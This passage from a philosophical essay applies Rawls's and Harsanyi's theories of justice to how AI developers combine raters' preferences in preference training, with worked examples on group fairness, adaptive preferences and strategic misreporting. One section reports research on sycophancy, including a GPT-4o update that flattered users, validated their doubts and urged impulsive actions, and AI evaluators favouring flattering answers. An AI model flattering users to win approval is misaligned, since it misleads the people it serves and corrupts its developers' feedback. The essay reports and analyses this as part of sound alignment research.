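| Group B is 20% of the population | 8.4, 6.8 | 2, 6 |
| Group B is 50% of the population | 6, 6.5 | 2, 6 |
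| Group B is 20%, in two equal halves | 8.4, 6.8 | 2, 1 |

The split has no effect on the average objective, but it switches the worst-group objective from Q to P. Everyone's reward stays the same, and the switch happens only because the developer no longer averages the people who get 1 point with the people who get 11.

Rawls faced the same problem with citizens. Farmers can be divided into dairy farmers, wheat farmers and so on, and he thought a theory that considered every such position would be unmanageable. He therefore judged institutions mainly from the position of an equal citizen and from people's places in the distribution of income and wealth. He added positions defined by sex, race or culture where basic rights depend on them. He admitted that any procedure for identifying the least advantaged "is bound to be somewhat ad hoc", and suggested counting either everyone with about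 the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median.

Dividing people into finer groups can keep a badly served minority from disappearing into a larger one, but the number of groups grows quickly when a developer combines several traits. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four marital statuses make 40 groups. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, train reward models to treat such groups similarly. They compare every group with one reference group, so 40 groups require 39 comparisons instead of the 780 needed to compare every pair. Their fairness guarantee still weakens as the smallest group shrinks, because the sampling error grows, doubling when that group has a quarter as many members.

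Small groups cause a further problem for the worst-group objective, which selects the lowest of many uncertain estimates. Suppose all 40 groups have a true reward of 6 and the developer estimates each with a standard error of 1. The lowest estimate will average about 3.8, so the developer would train the model for a group whose estimate was low only by chance.

I think a developer should choose the groups before seeing their rewards, based on traits that people can't easily change and that plausibly affect how well a model serves them, such as dialect or disability. Each group also needs enough raters for a reliable estimate. These rules would stop a developer from splitting group B just to get P, though some arbitrariness would remain. If one half of group B speaks a dialect that Q handles badly, the developer has a good reason to separate the halves, and the low score of 1 deserves attention.

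### When the developer knows who everyone is

A developer who compares group rewards may know each rater's age, country and answers. Harsanyi's version of the veil allows this, because he never required real ignorance. In the essay reprinted by Sen and Williams, he says that someone comparing capitalism with socialism may know their own social position, as long as they try their best to disregard it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this kind of effort to how a mathematician ignores personal facts while working on a proof. Rawls was less confident about how well people can do it. He expected our own inclinations to influence us when we try to reason as the parties in the original position do, though he thought this did not affect what the parties themselves would choose.

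Rawls's four stages offer a more practical reply. People learn more as they move from principles to particular cases. At each stage, Rawls gives them the information they need for the task and excludes whatever is likely to bias them or set them against each other. Legislators, for example, know about their society's economy but not about their own circumstances.

A developer could follow a similar order. The people who choose the objective could know roughly how many users speak each dialect without knowing how any group scores P or Q. They would decide whom to count, where to draw the group lines and how to combine the rewards. Other staff would then use the raters' identities to fit the reward models and apply the rule. Knowing the identities at that stage would do no harm, provided nobody could change the rule.

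Without such a separation, a developer can choose whichever impartial-sounding rule gives the result they want. Suppose most of the paying customers are in group A, so the developer would like to release P. The developer could adopt the average objective and use the raters' shares instead of the users', or adopt the worst-group objective and split group B. Either choice might look reasonable to someone who did not know its purpose. Rawls remarks that no one behind the veil would propose special privileges for people born on a sunny day, because no one could tell whether they would benefit. A developer who has seen the scores can tell whether a division would benefit them, so they may have a reason to propose one that is equally odd.

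The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with John Locke's social contract, in which people know their sex, race and wealth when they agree on a government. Those with property can use their stronger position to get favourable terms. Everyone might then rationally agree to an unjust state in which only propertied white men vote, because even those denied the vote would gain something from having a government.

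Raters may also foresee who benefits, and some could then misreport what they want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a condition for preventing this. For each person, other people's reports must determine a menu of possible model behaviours, and the developer must release the behaviour on that menu that the person likes best. A person then gains nothing by lying, since their report cannot change the menu. One method that satisfies the condition draws a participant at random and trains the model on that person's preferences alone. This can reduce welfare, as the earlier estimate of a 26% loss on language model answers suggests.

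### Is an anonymous user behind a veil?

A deployed model often answers people it cannot identify. If someone in group A and someone in group B type the same words, and the model knows nothing else about them, it must give both the same answer or the same mixture of answers. This might seem to put the model behind a veil of ignorance.

The resemblance to the original position is weak. The veil stops choosers from favouring themselves, but a model that answers a question has no place of its own among the users. The user does have a place, and she knows what it is even when the model does not, so her anonymity gives her no reason to be impartial. She can still rephrase her question, complain to the developer or campaign for a model that suits people like her.

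A developer can also estimate the odds of being in each position by counting users, so anonymity fits Harsanyi's calculation of expected utility better than Rawls's argument for maximin. Anonymity also comes at the wrong stage for Rawls. He lifts the veil before anyone applies rules to particular people, whereas an anonymous model has the least information about people when it answers them.

The model is also often only partly ignorant of a user's group. Suppose a dialect phrase appears in 60% of first messages from group B and 5% of those from group A. Among 1,000 new users, 200 belong to group B and 120 of them use the phrase, as do 40 of the 800 in group A. Someone who uses the phrase therefore has a 75% chance of being in group B. For these users, P's expected reward is 4 and Q's is 6.25, so even under the average objective, the model would answer them as Q would.

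Choi and colleagues note that a classifier could infer a user's attributes, and they distinguish attributes that a model may use from those that should not influence it. In their example, an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a pupil's age but not gender. Training a model to ignore an attribute it could easily detect comes closer to Harsanyi's idea of disregarding information than using a model that lacks the information. But ignoring an attribute brings back the need to aggregate. If girls and boys tended to want different explanations, a tutor that ignored gender would have to use one approach for all of them or ask each pupil.

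### Memory, personalisation and regional versions

Many conflicts between P and Q would disappear if the model had enough information about its users, which could come from earlier conversations or from users' descriptions of what they like. If it always identified the groups correctly, it could behave like P for group A and like Q for group B, and both groups would do as well as in the earlier example of two competing companies.

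Imperfect recognition can still help. If the model identifies each user's group correctly 90% of the time, group A gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7 points and group B gets 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6. The average is about 8.9, still higher than P's 8.4, and group B does almost as well as under Q. But the mistakes may not be evenly distributed, because the model would have less information about new users and people who turn off memory for privacy. The developer would still need a default for these users, and choosing it means combining the preferences of people whom the model can't tell apart.

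Regional versions use less information about each person. They can help because values differ between countries. Agarwal and colleagues used survey answers about values to predict which of five countries a respondent came from, and were right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. But changing a model's language is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work that found regional models "fluent but foreign", meaning that they could write in a local language but still expressed American values.

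Agarwal and colleagues tried to fix this without recruiting raters in each country. They had language models turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons between possible responses. In tests on five countries, training on one country's comparisons brought a model's responses closer to that country's values, with errors up to 27.7% lower than under strong alternative methods. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting responses more representative of their country. But the researchers asked them which response was more typical of their country's values, not which they would rather receive, so a model could do well on this test and still suit many citizens badly.

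Zhang and colleagues found disagreement within each country, so a regional version still has to aggregate. Suppose group B makes up 60% of users in one country and 5% in another. If the developer maximises the average in each, the first country gets Q and the second gets P. This is better for group B in the first country, but its members in the second still get only 2 points, and they are now an even smaller minority of the people the developer counts.

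Personalisation can't settle disputes between users and the people affected by the assistant's outputs. An assistant that learns a recruiter's taste for curt letters will write them more reliably, but it has no profile of the 200 applicants who receive them.

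## Preferences in place of primary goods

After deciding whose positions count, a developer must decide what to compare between them. A group reward reflects how well a model satisfies the preferences raters have shown. Rawls refused to measure advantage by satisfaction, and Harsanyi counted preferences only after correcting them, so neither would have applied his formula to raters' choices as they stand.

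### Expensive tastes

Rawls explained why he uses primary goods as his measure in *Social Unity and Primary Goods*, an essay in Sen and Williams's edited collection. Citizens of a free society disagree about what makes a life good, so they cannot agree on a public scale of how well each person's life is going. They can more easily agree on what people need to pursue almost any aim. Rawls assumes citizens have two basic interests, the first in being able to cooperate on fair terms and the second in being able to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. Freedom of conscience serves the second interest whatever someone believes, and income serves it whatever they want to buy. Anyone can check who has these goods without asking how people feel.

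In Rawls's example, one person is content with milk, bread and beans, while another is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. To satisfy them equally, society would have to give more money to the second person. Rawls thinks this would be unfair to the first, who has presumably adjusted their tastes over the years to the income they could expect. In his view, society is responsible for giving people fair shares, and citizens are responsible for fitting their aims to those shares. Wanting something badly doesn't give anyone a claim to it, just as objecting strongly to a religion doesn't give people a right to suppress it.

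Suppose two users pay the same subscription for an AI model. One is happy with a plain paragraph, and the other gives low scores to anything but a long, polished essay that costs ten times as much to generate. On Rawls's view, the low scores do not show that the second user is worse off or deserves a larger share of the computing power.

The argument assumes that people can revise what they want. People can learn to live with shorter answers, but a blind person cannot choose to see, and changing one's first language is very hard. A blind user's low score may therefore reflect an unmet need, yet it would look the same as one from someone with expensive tastes. Rawls set aside special medical needs in his essay. He suggested that Sen's approach, which looks at what people are able to do, might be an essential complement to primary goods.

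### What a choice between two answers records

Suppose a user with flu asks whether antibiotics will help. One output correctly says no. The other says, in a warmer tone, that they might, and a rater picks it. The rater may like the tone, believe that antibiotics cure flu, think it unkind to disappoint someone who is ill, or be following instructions to reward empathy. In every case, the developer records only the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one.

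What the developer should do with a rater's choice depends on the rater's reason for it. A taste is some evidence of what the rater would enjoy as a user. A belief about antibiotics is true or false regardless of how many raters share it. A moral judgment about how to treat sick people is not a report on the rater's own welfare. If the rater was following instructions, the choice reflects the developer's values, so the developer learns nothing about what people want by counting it as the rater's preference.

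Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three preference datasets. They used an AI grader to judge whether a user's claim deserved agreement and how far each response agreed with it. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. When their claims about morality or personal relationships were invalid, they preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values, the difference was −2.3 points. The datasets contain different conversations, so the raters' instructions may not explain the whole gap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends partly on who is asked and what judgment they are asked to make.

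### When group B expects little

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes*, another essay in Sen and Williams, to describe what he called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what is available. A utilitarian who looks only at the fox's preferences would see no loss in keeping it from the grapes, even though it stopped wanting them because it could not have them. Elster distinguishes this adaptation, which happens without the person choosing it, from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised.

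Suppose earlier models misread group B's dialect for years, so its members have learned to expect little. They now score model P at 8 instead of 2, although its answers are the same. Or suppose group A has become hard to please and scores every answer 6 points lower.

| | Model P: A, B | Model Q: A, B | Lowest: P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10, 2 | 7, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Group B expects little | 10, 8 | 7, 6 | 8, 6 |
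| Group A is hard to please | 4, 2 | 1, 6 | 2, 1 |

In the second row, the worst-group objective switches from Q to P, so the rule meant to protect group B no longer does. It would switch even if group B also raised its score for Q, because Q's lowest reward cannot exceed group A's score of 7. With the table's scores, both groups prefer P, so even the Pareto condition now favours it. In the third row, group B loses Q because group A has become more demanding. The average objective selects P in all three rows, so it corrects neither error.

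Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by whether the change in preference lasts. People who come to prefer an option because they have learned about it usually still prefer it after losing it, whereas a preference that comes from adaptation tends to reverse. A developer could give some members of group B model Q for a month, ask which model they prefer, return them to P and ask again. If they still preferred Q, they would probably have learned something about it. The test is not conclusive, because Elster points out that addiction can also be irreversible.

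Better service may even lower a group's scores. Elster discusses a study that found American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in services where it was more likely. One possible explanation is that people begin to want something when they see a real chance of getting it. If Q worked well in group B's dialect, its members might start noticing mistakes they used to ignore, and a developer could misread their complaints as a sign that Q was worse.

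Rawls sides with the person who has adjusted to a modest income, but he expects people to adjust only to a fair share. When people have adjusted to an unfair share, measuring their satisfaction will not reveal the unfairness. Measuring their primary goods still will, because people do not become richer or freer when they stop minding what they lack.

### Manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi wanted to satisfy people's true preferences, which he defined in his essay in Sen and Williams as those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The preferences people show in their behaviour, which he called manifest preferences, may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. The rater who believes that antibiotics cure flu presumably wants sick people to get well, and so has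 a true preference for the correct answer.

Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if someone would keep them when fully informed. He based morality on goodwill towards others, and thought that goodwill towards one person could not require us to help them hurt another. If most raters enjoyed jokes that humiliate a minority, he would not count their pleasure in the humiliation. But it would be difficult to separate that pleasure from their enjoyment of a clever joke. Harsanyi acknowledged that there was still no satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

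Harsanyi therefore averages corrected preferences. A developer who averages raw choices can cite his argument only if those choices are close to what informed raters would choose.

### Flattery, length and confidence

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Its early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

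A small number of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company had used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check shared a weakness with the training. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users often rate advice before they can tell whether it was good.

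Experiments have found a similar pattern. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. People whose model affirmed their actions rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more than people whose model did not. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers could not know who was at fault in these conflicts, so a second experiment, with 804 people, is also relevant. It used written conflicts where most earlier readers had blamed the user, and participants again rated the affirming responses 9% higher in quality. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, so they may not have noticed the flattery.

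People may also like a more accurate model less. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version that put accuracy before agreement finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering one 4.47. The accuracy test and the conversations were different tasks, so these results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. Participants may have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement.

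Some people may want a flattering model without thinking that it gives better advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

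Raters may also take length and citations as signs of quality. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by members of the public on answers from models that search the web. *SciArena* (2025) covers 20,832 votes by 102 researchers on answers about scientific literature. Each researcher had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training. In the table, a positive figure means answers with more of a feature tended to win.

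| | Members of the public | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Citations that do not support the claim | 0.273 | −0.154 |

The public favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, while the researchers penalised citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, since the researchers also saw different questions and more uniform formatting. These findings are correlations, and a longer answer can be better because it contains more useful detail.

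The evidence on confidence is less direct. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's answer with its stated confidence, but they were not choosing between outputs. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants agreed with a model's wrong answers 78.2% of the time and with its right answers 67.2% of the time, which the paper attributes to the choice of hard questions. People are also likely to want help with such questions, and their ratings of the answers would be a poor guide to accuracy.

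Raters do not always reward flattery, however. Across all the claims Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, preferred responses were only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more agreeable in the three datasets, and the gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. A small bias can still matter if the developer optimises strongly against the reward model. Checking whether raters agree may not reveal this bias because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, shared working conditions can bias them all in the same direction.

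### Who should correct a preference?

A developer that corrects raters' preferences may be replacing their judgment with its own. A company could decide, for example, that users who dislike advertisements would welcome them if they understood its finances. Harsanyi answered that a person's own wants must remain the final test of what is good for them. But nobody has all the relevant facts or reasons perfectly, so someone has to estimate what people would want if they were better informed.

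Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asks why we should satisfy the preferences people would have instead of those they do have. He grants that some corrections are easy to accept. If Jones wants to go to Chicago to see a friend, not knowing that the friend has moved to Los Angeles, telling him helps him get what he already wants. It is harder to justify overriding a desire for something a person wants for its own sake, such as artistic achievement, on the grounds that the desire began with a childhood misunderstanding. Satisfying a hypothetical desire may do nothing for the person and may frustrate the desire they actually have.

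A rater who picks a false answer because they think it is true is like Jones, and the developer can correct the mistake without questioning the rater's aims. Someone who knowingly enjoys flattery is a harder case. The developer could explain its likely effects, but if the person still wanted it, Harsanyi's theory would give no obvious reason to refuse unless the flattery harmed others. Cheng and colleagues' finding about repairing relationships suggests that flattery sometimes does harm others.

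It would be better to let raters correct themselves where possible. The developer could show them an independent fact-check and ask them to choose again, or ask users about advice a month after they received it. This would cost more, and someone would still have to choose the fact-checkers. Using another AI model to make the corrections could make matters worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI evaluators favoured sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

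A developer that leaves preferences uncorrected is also making a decision. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI wrote that interpreting user feedback correctly was ultimately its own responsibility. A developer can make it easier for others to check how it handles that responsibility by publishing which preferences it corrects and why.

### Primary goods for people who use AI

Rawls compiled his list of primary goods by asking what citizens need to cooperate fairly and to pursue and revise their own aims, not by surveying what they want. Accurate information seems to qualify, since people need it to carry out almost any plan and to discover when a plan is mistaken. Access matters too, because a model is useless to someone who cannot afford it or whose screen reader does not work with it.

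Equal respect is close to the social bases of self-respect, which are already on Rawls's list of primary goods. These are features of institutions rather than feelings, so a model that flatters users may make them feel better about themselves without providing this good. Explaining a tax form as carefully to someone writing in a minority dialect as to anyone else does more to provide it.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to measure. Suppose each group asks the same factual questions in its own words, and experts check the answers. P is right 90% of the time for group A and 60% for group B, while Q is right 85% and 80% of the time. Both models average 84% across the population, but maximising the lowest accuracy selects Q, because its lowest figure is 80% and P's is 60%. This holds however content group B has become with P.

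A developer could use these results in training. OpenAI says its reward signals already consider correctness as well as whether users like the answers. A stricter method would require a minimum accuracy, such as 75% for every group, and use preferences only to choose among models that meet it. This works best where a program or an expert can check the answer. Many moral and political questions have no agreed answer to check against.

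To test for equal respect, a developer could send the same request in several dialects and compare how often the model refuses and how much it explains. People would still have to judge whether an answer is condescending. Members of the affected group are probably best at noticing condescension, but some may have grown used to it. Access depends more on prices and product design than on preference training, though a developer can train a smaller model that costs less to run.

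These goods can conflict, since a larger model may be more accurate but too expensive for some users. In his essay, Rawls does not say exactly how to weigh primary goods against each other. Elster points out that comparing different bundles of them requires preferences, so the problem of sour grapes can return. For example, if group B is used to unreliable answers, its members may undervalue accuracy relative to price.

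Rawls also limited primary goods to questions about the basic structure. In his chapter in Sen and Williams, he notes that we choose birthday presents by what will please someone, while a doctor considers what a patient needs to get well. Similarly, preferences are a reasonable guide to the length and humour of an assistant's answers. They are a poor guide for a model that people use to check whether they qualify for a benefit, because a claimant who is wrongly advised not to apply may still rate the answer highly if it is friendly.

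## Could people accept the rule once they know their place?

Rawls's parties also think about life after the veil lifts. They ask whether whoever ends up worst off could keep the agreement, whether everyone could know the rule, and whether people would go on supporting it. None of these questions depends on the maximin rule. The average objective selects model P, which leaves group B worse off, and the worst-group objective selects model Q, which leaves group A worse off.

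### Promises that people could keep

The parties promise one another to live by the principles they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this promise to a marriage or the Mayflower Compact rather than a sale, because it commits people to a shared purpose. The agreement is final and nobody may make it in bad faith, so the parties must refuse any principle they suspect they could not honour if they ended up in the worst position. Rawls called the difficulty of keeping such a promise the strains of commitment. He thought few people could willingly support a society that lowered their life prospects to give more to those already better off.

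Harsanyi's chooser makes no promises, so it cannot make one in bad faith. But Harsanyi could still count the strain as a loss of utility. He argued that people value freedom from burdensome moral duties, and that the moral code with the highest average utility would therefore demand much less than constant self-sacrifice.

If users did have to commit for life, Q would be easier to accept than P, since the losers under Q would still have 7 points, while the losers under P would have 2. But the worst-group objective sometimes requires more of the losers. In the earlier example of investors and people claiming welfare benefits, it took 3 points from each claimant to give each investor 1. The claimants would probably find that harder to accept than the investors would find the alternative.

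In practice, raters agree only to do a task, and users can often leave. Suppose members of group B could get 5 points from another company's model. If they would lose 1 point by switching, they will leave P and won't have to accept it. If they would lose 4 points, perhaps because they couldn't take years of saved conversations with them, they will stay with P for its 2 points. The developer can't conclude from their staying that they accept the rule.

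The argument becomes stronger again as the alternatives get worse, especially for people whose employer or government chooses the model for them. They haven't promised to accept the result either, but they must live with it as if they had.

Some people may do worse than they would with no training on preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also used its data on language model answers to estimate how individuals would fare under several rules. Under both pooled training and the rule with the highest average, some did worse than if the model had picked between the answers at random. A floor could prevent this, but it imposed large losses on everyone else, mostly to protect a small number of people, so it would move some of the strain to the majority.

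### Could the developer explain the rule?

Rawls's publicity condition requires that citizens know the principles that govern them. A related condition limits the principles' complexity so that ordinary people, not just experts, can use them. Some utilitarians disagree with the publicity condition. Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought utilitarianism might work better if only "an enlightened few" knew about it. Rawls held that free and equal people should not have to be deceived about the terms on which they cooperate.

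Developers already publish documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its models, so users can read the intended rules and object to them. But such a document can set out every rule for behaviour without showing a member of group B how much raters like her counted. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is itself made by combining people's views about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

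A developer can truthfully say that it trained a model on people's preferences without saying how it combined them, and the method can greatly change how often the model gives each answer. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote among raters before fitting the reward model. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer y to answer z. If the developer uses every rater's choice, the trained model in the earlier example with β = 1 produces y four times as often as z. If five raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, y wins about 94% of the time, and the model produces y about 16 times as often as z.

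Full disclosure would cover who the raters were, how the developer combined their choices and how strongly it optimised the model against the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the aggregation rule more explicit, so a developer who uses one at least has a rule to publish. With pooled training, the weight given to different preferences depends on who joined the pool, and the developer may not know it without counting the raters.

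The developer could explain either objective in one sentence. It could tell group B, "We chose P because four times as many people wanted it, and together they gained more than you lost." People accept similar explanations after an election, though less readily if they lose every time. The developer could tell group A, "We chose Q because P served group B much worse than Q serves you." Many people would accept that if P misread group B's medical questions. They might not if the dispute was about the length of answers, or if group B was one person in a thousand.

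However, unless the developer had put the groups' scores on a common scale, it would honestly have to admit that it did not know whether group A's loss was larger than group B's gain, or whether group B was worse off at all. This would undermine both explanations. A limit on dangerous medical errors in every group is easier to defend in public, because everyone can understand what the developer measured and why it matters.

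Rawls also connected publicity with self-respect. He thought a public principle of utility would treat the less fortunate as means to other people's ends and so damage their sense of their own worth. Harsanyi found this a forced reading of Kant. He argued that using someone as a means is using their body or abilities without proper concern for their interests, and that declining to give them a resource does not count. If it did, he added, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would treat everyone else as means.

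Harsanyi's reply seems right about the length of answers, since nobody loses self-respect because a model tends to write long paragraphs. But if a developer announced that it would not fix its model's errors in a dialect because too few people spoke it, the speakers could reasonably take this as a statement about their standing, even if the developer had used nobody as a means.

### Would people go on supporting it?

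Rawls wanted a conception of justice to generate its own support, so that people who grow up under just institutions would come to want to uphold them from a sense of justice and not only out of self-interest. He expected people to become attached to institutions that serve their good and to resent those that sacrifice it. He thought a society that guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised average utility might still leave its poorest members resentful and withdrawn from public life.

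Something similar could happen with feedback. If members of group B report the same problem for a year and nothing changes, they may stop reporting it. The developer would then know less about them and might serve them worse. But members of group A could also stop reporting problems if the worst-group objective always overrode their feedback.

Harsanyi objected that Rawls's just society, where citizens and legislators always act from a sense of justice, was unlike any that historians or political scientists knew. The political scientist Anthony Downs had modelled voters and politicians as self-interested, and Harsanyi thought this model was accurate enough to count against Rawls. He added that whole societies had stayed public-spirited only briefly, as in revolutions or popular wars, and had often become fanatical when they did.

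He also thought self-interest could be useful. Steelworkers who press for their own interests know what they need, while a distant millionaire who campaigns for them may be wrong about it. Similarly, raters who speak a dialect notice when a model misreads it, but well-meaning outsiders may not. A developer should therefore expect raters to favour themselves, and should choose a rule that still works when they do.

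### When raters misreport what they want

Both objectives reward dishonest scores. In the table, each false score helps the group that gives it.

| | Model P: A, B | Model Q: A, B | Average: P, Q | Lowest: P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 10, 2 | 7, 6 | 8.4, 6.8 | 2, 6 |
| Group A scores Q at 1 | 10, 2 | 1, 6 | 8.4, 2.0 | 2, 1 |
| Group B scores P at −10 | 10, −10 | 7, 6 | 6.0, 6.8 | −10, 6 |

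Group A gets P under the worst-group objective by pretending that Q would make it the worst-off group. Group B gets Q under the average objective by exaggerating how much it dislikes P.

Small groups have to exaggerate more under the average objective. If group B were 1% of the population, it would have to score P below −291 to get Q. Under the worst-group objective, a group of any size can control the result by seeming badly off. Limiting scores to between 0 and 10 also protects only the average objective. Even if group B exaggerated as much as it could, P would still win with an average of 8 to Q's 7.6, while group A could still get P under the worst-group objective by scoring Q at 0. If both groups exaggerated as much as the scale allowed, the average objective would become a majority vote and the worst-group objective would produce a tie.

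Raters who only compare outputs can't write down a false score, but they can exaggerate by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. A rater with a true gap of 3 points would pick the better output about 95% of the time, so one who picks it every time will appear to care much more. Where the developer sets the zero determines whether this exaggeration lowers one model's score or raises the other's.

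Raters could also manipulate methods that sort them by their answers. A member of group A could answer like group B on most questions, be placed in group B's cluster, and then vote with group A on the question they care about most.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises average welfare is strategy-proof, so a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the paper's example for MaxMin-RLHF, one rater values output A at 0.5 and output B at 0.75, while the other values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The method picks A because its lowest value is higher. If the first rater pretends to value A at 0, the method picks B and that rater gains 0.25. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can destroy almost all the welfare that the average-maximising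 method would otherwise produce.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* that if a group puts some value on every output but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite. They also report experiments with real language models in which misreporting benefited those who did it. The proofs and experiments show that raters could gain by lying, but they aren't evidence that raters actually lie. Paid raters often have little to gain from it, but a driver who rates routes for a navigation app might well mark down a shortcut past their own house.

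Making the aggregation rule public can make the problem worse. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assumes that raters who know it may give untruthful feedback. A developer could keep the rule secret, as Sidgwick might have advised, but it would be better to find one that raters can't exploit even when they know it.

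### Rules that make honesty safe

A median resists exaggeration better than an average. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), two people rate an answer at 6 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person rates honestly, the average is 5. By giving the answer 0 instead, they can pull the average down to 4, closer to their own view, but the median stays at 6.

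Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to training. They estimate how much each rater cares about each trait of an output, such as brevity, and take the median for each trait. If the developer can adjust every trait independently, a rater can gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain roughly halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons.

But the median does not reflect how strongly people feel. If 80% of raters belong to group A and share its tastes, the median rater on every trait is in group A, so group B loses every disagreement, however much its members care. The method comes close to the highest average welfare only when the median is close to the mean, and the two can be far apart in a lopsided split like this one.

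No rule can avoid such drawbacks altogether. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without extra assumptions, any fully strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 point to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and they all share a second choice worth nearly 1 point to each. Choosing the shared answer gives them almost 100 points in total, while letting one rater decide, even one drawn at random, gives them about 1.

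*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a larger family of strategy-proof rules that decide each question by a separate vote. More support for an answer must never make the model less likely to give it, and the developer must set each person's weight before seeing their choices. People then lose nothing by voting honestly, even if they do not know the weights.

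This family includes majority vote, which selects P over Q, and the earlier rule of following a randomly chosen rater each time. With 80% of raters in group A, the random rule behaves like P 80% of the time, giving group A 9.4 points and group B 2.8, for an average of 8.08. The random rule is easy to explain, raters can't exploit it, and group B gets something. I find it a reasonable way to settle the length of an answer, but it would be a terrible way to decide whether to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

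Sun and colleagues instead have each group pay an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others. Among 100 users, group A's presence changes the choice from Q to P. Group B loses 80 points in total as a result, so group A pays the equivalent of 80 points. If group B lied to get Q, it would pay the equivalent of 240 points to gain 80. This could work for hospitals that share the cost of training one model, an example Sun and colleagues give. It would be unfair in a public service, where the same payment is harder for poorer people to make.

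Some procedures don't need protection against misreporting. *The Alignment Game* (2025) models two parties who repeatedly curate a system's outputs, and proves that neither can improve its long-run result by misreporting. But most preference training involves many raters, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) observes that existing methods for adjusting raters' weights largely assume the raters are honest.

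Strategy-proofness is also weaker than what Rawls meant by stability. It gives people a reason to rate honestly, but someone can rate honestly and still think the rule unjust.

### Premises or tests?

Scanlon noticed that all of Rawls's arguments from the original position, except the maximin argument, depend on what people in the resulting society could accept. He concluded that the original position was unnecessary, because we could ask directly whether a principle is justifiable to those people. Rawls links the agreement in the original position to citizens' later endorsement. The parties choose principles that real citizens could go on to endorse, and they reason partly from what they know those citizens could endorse.

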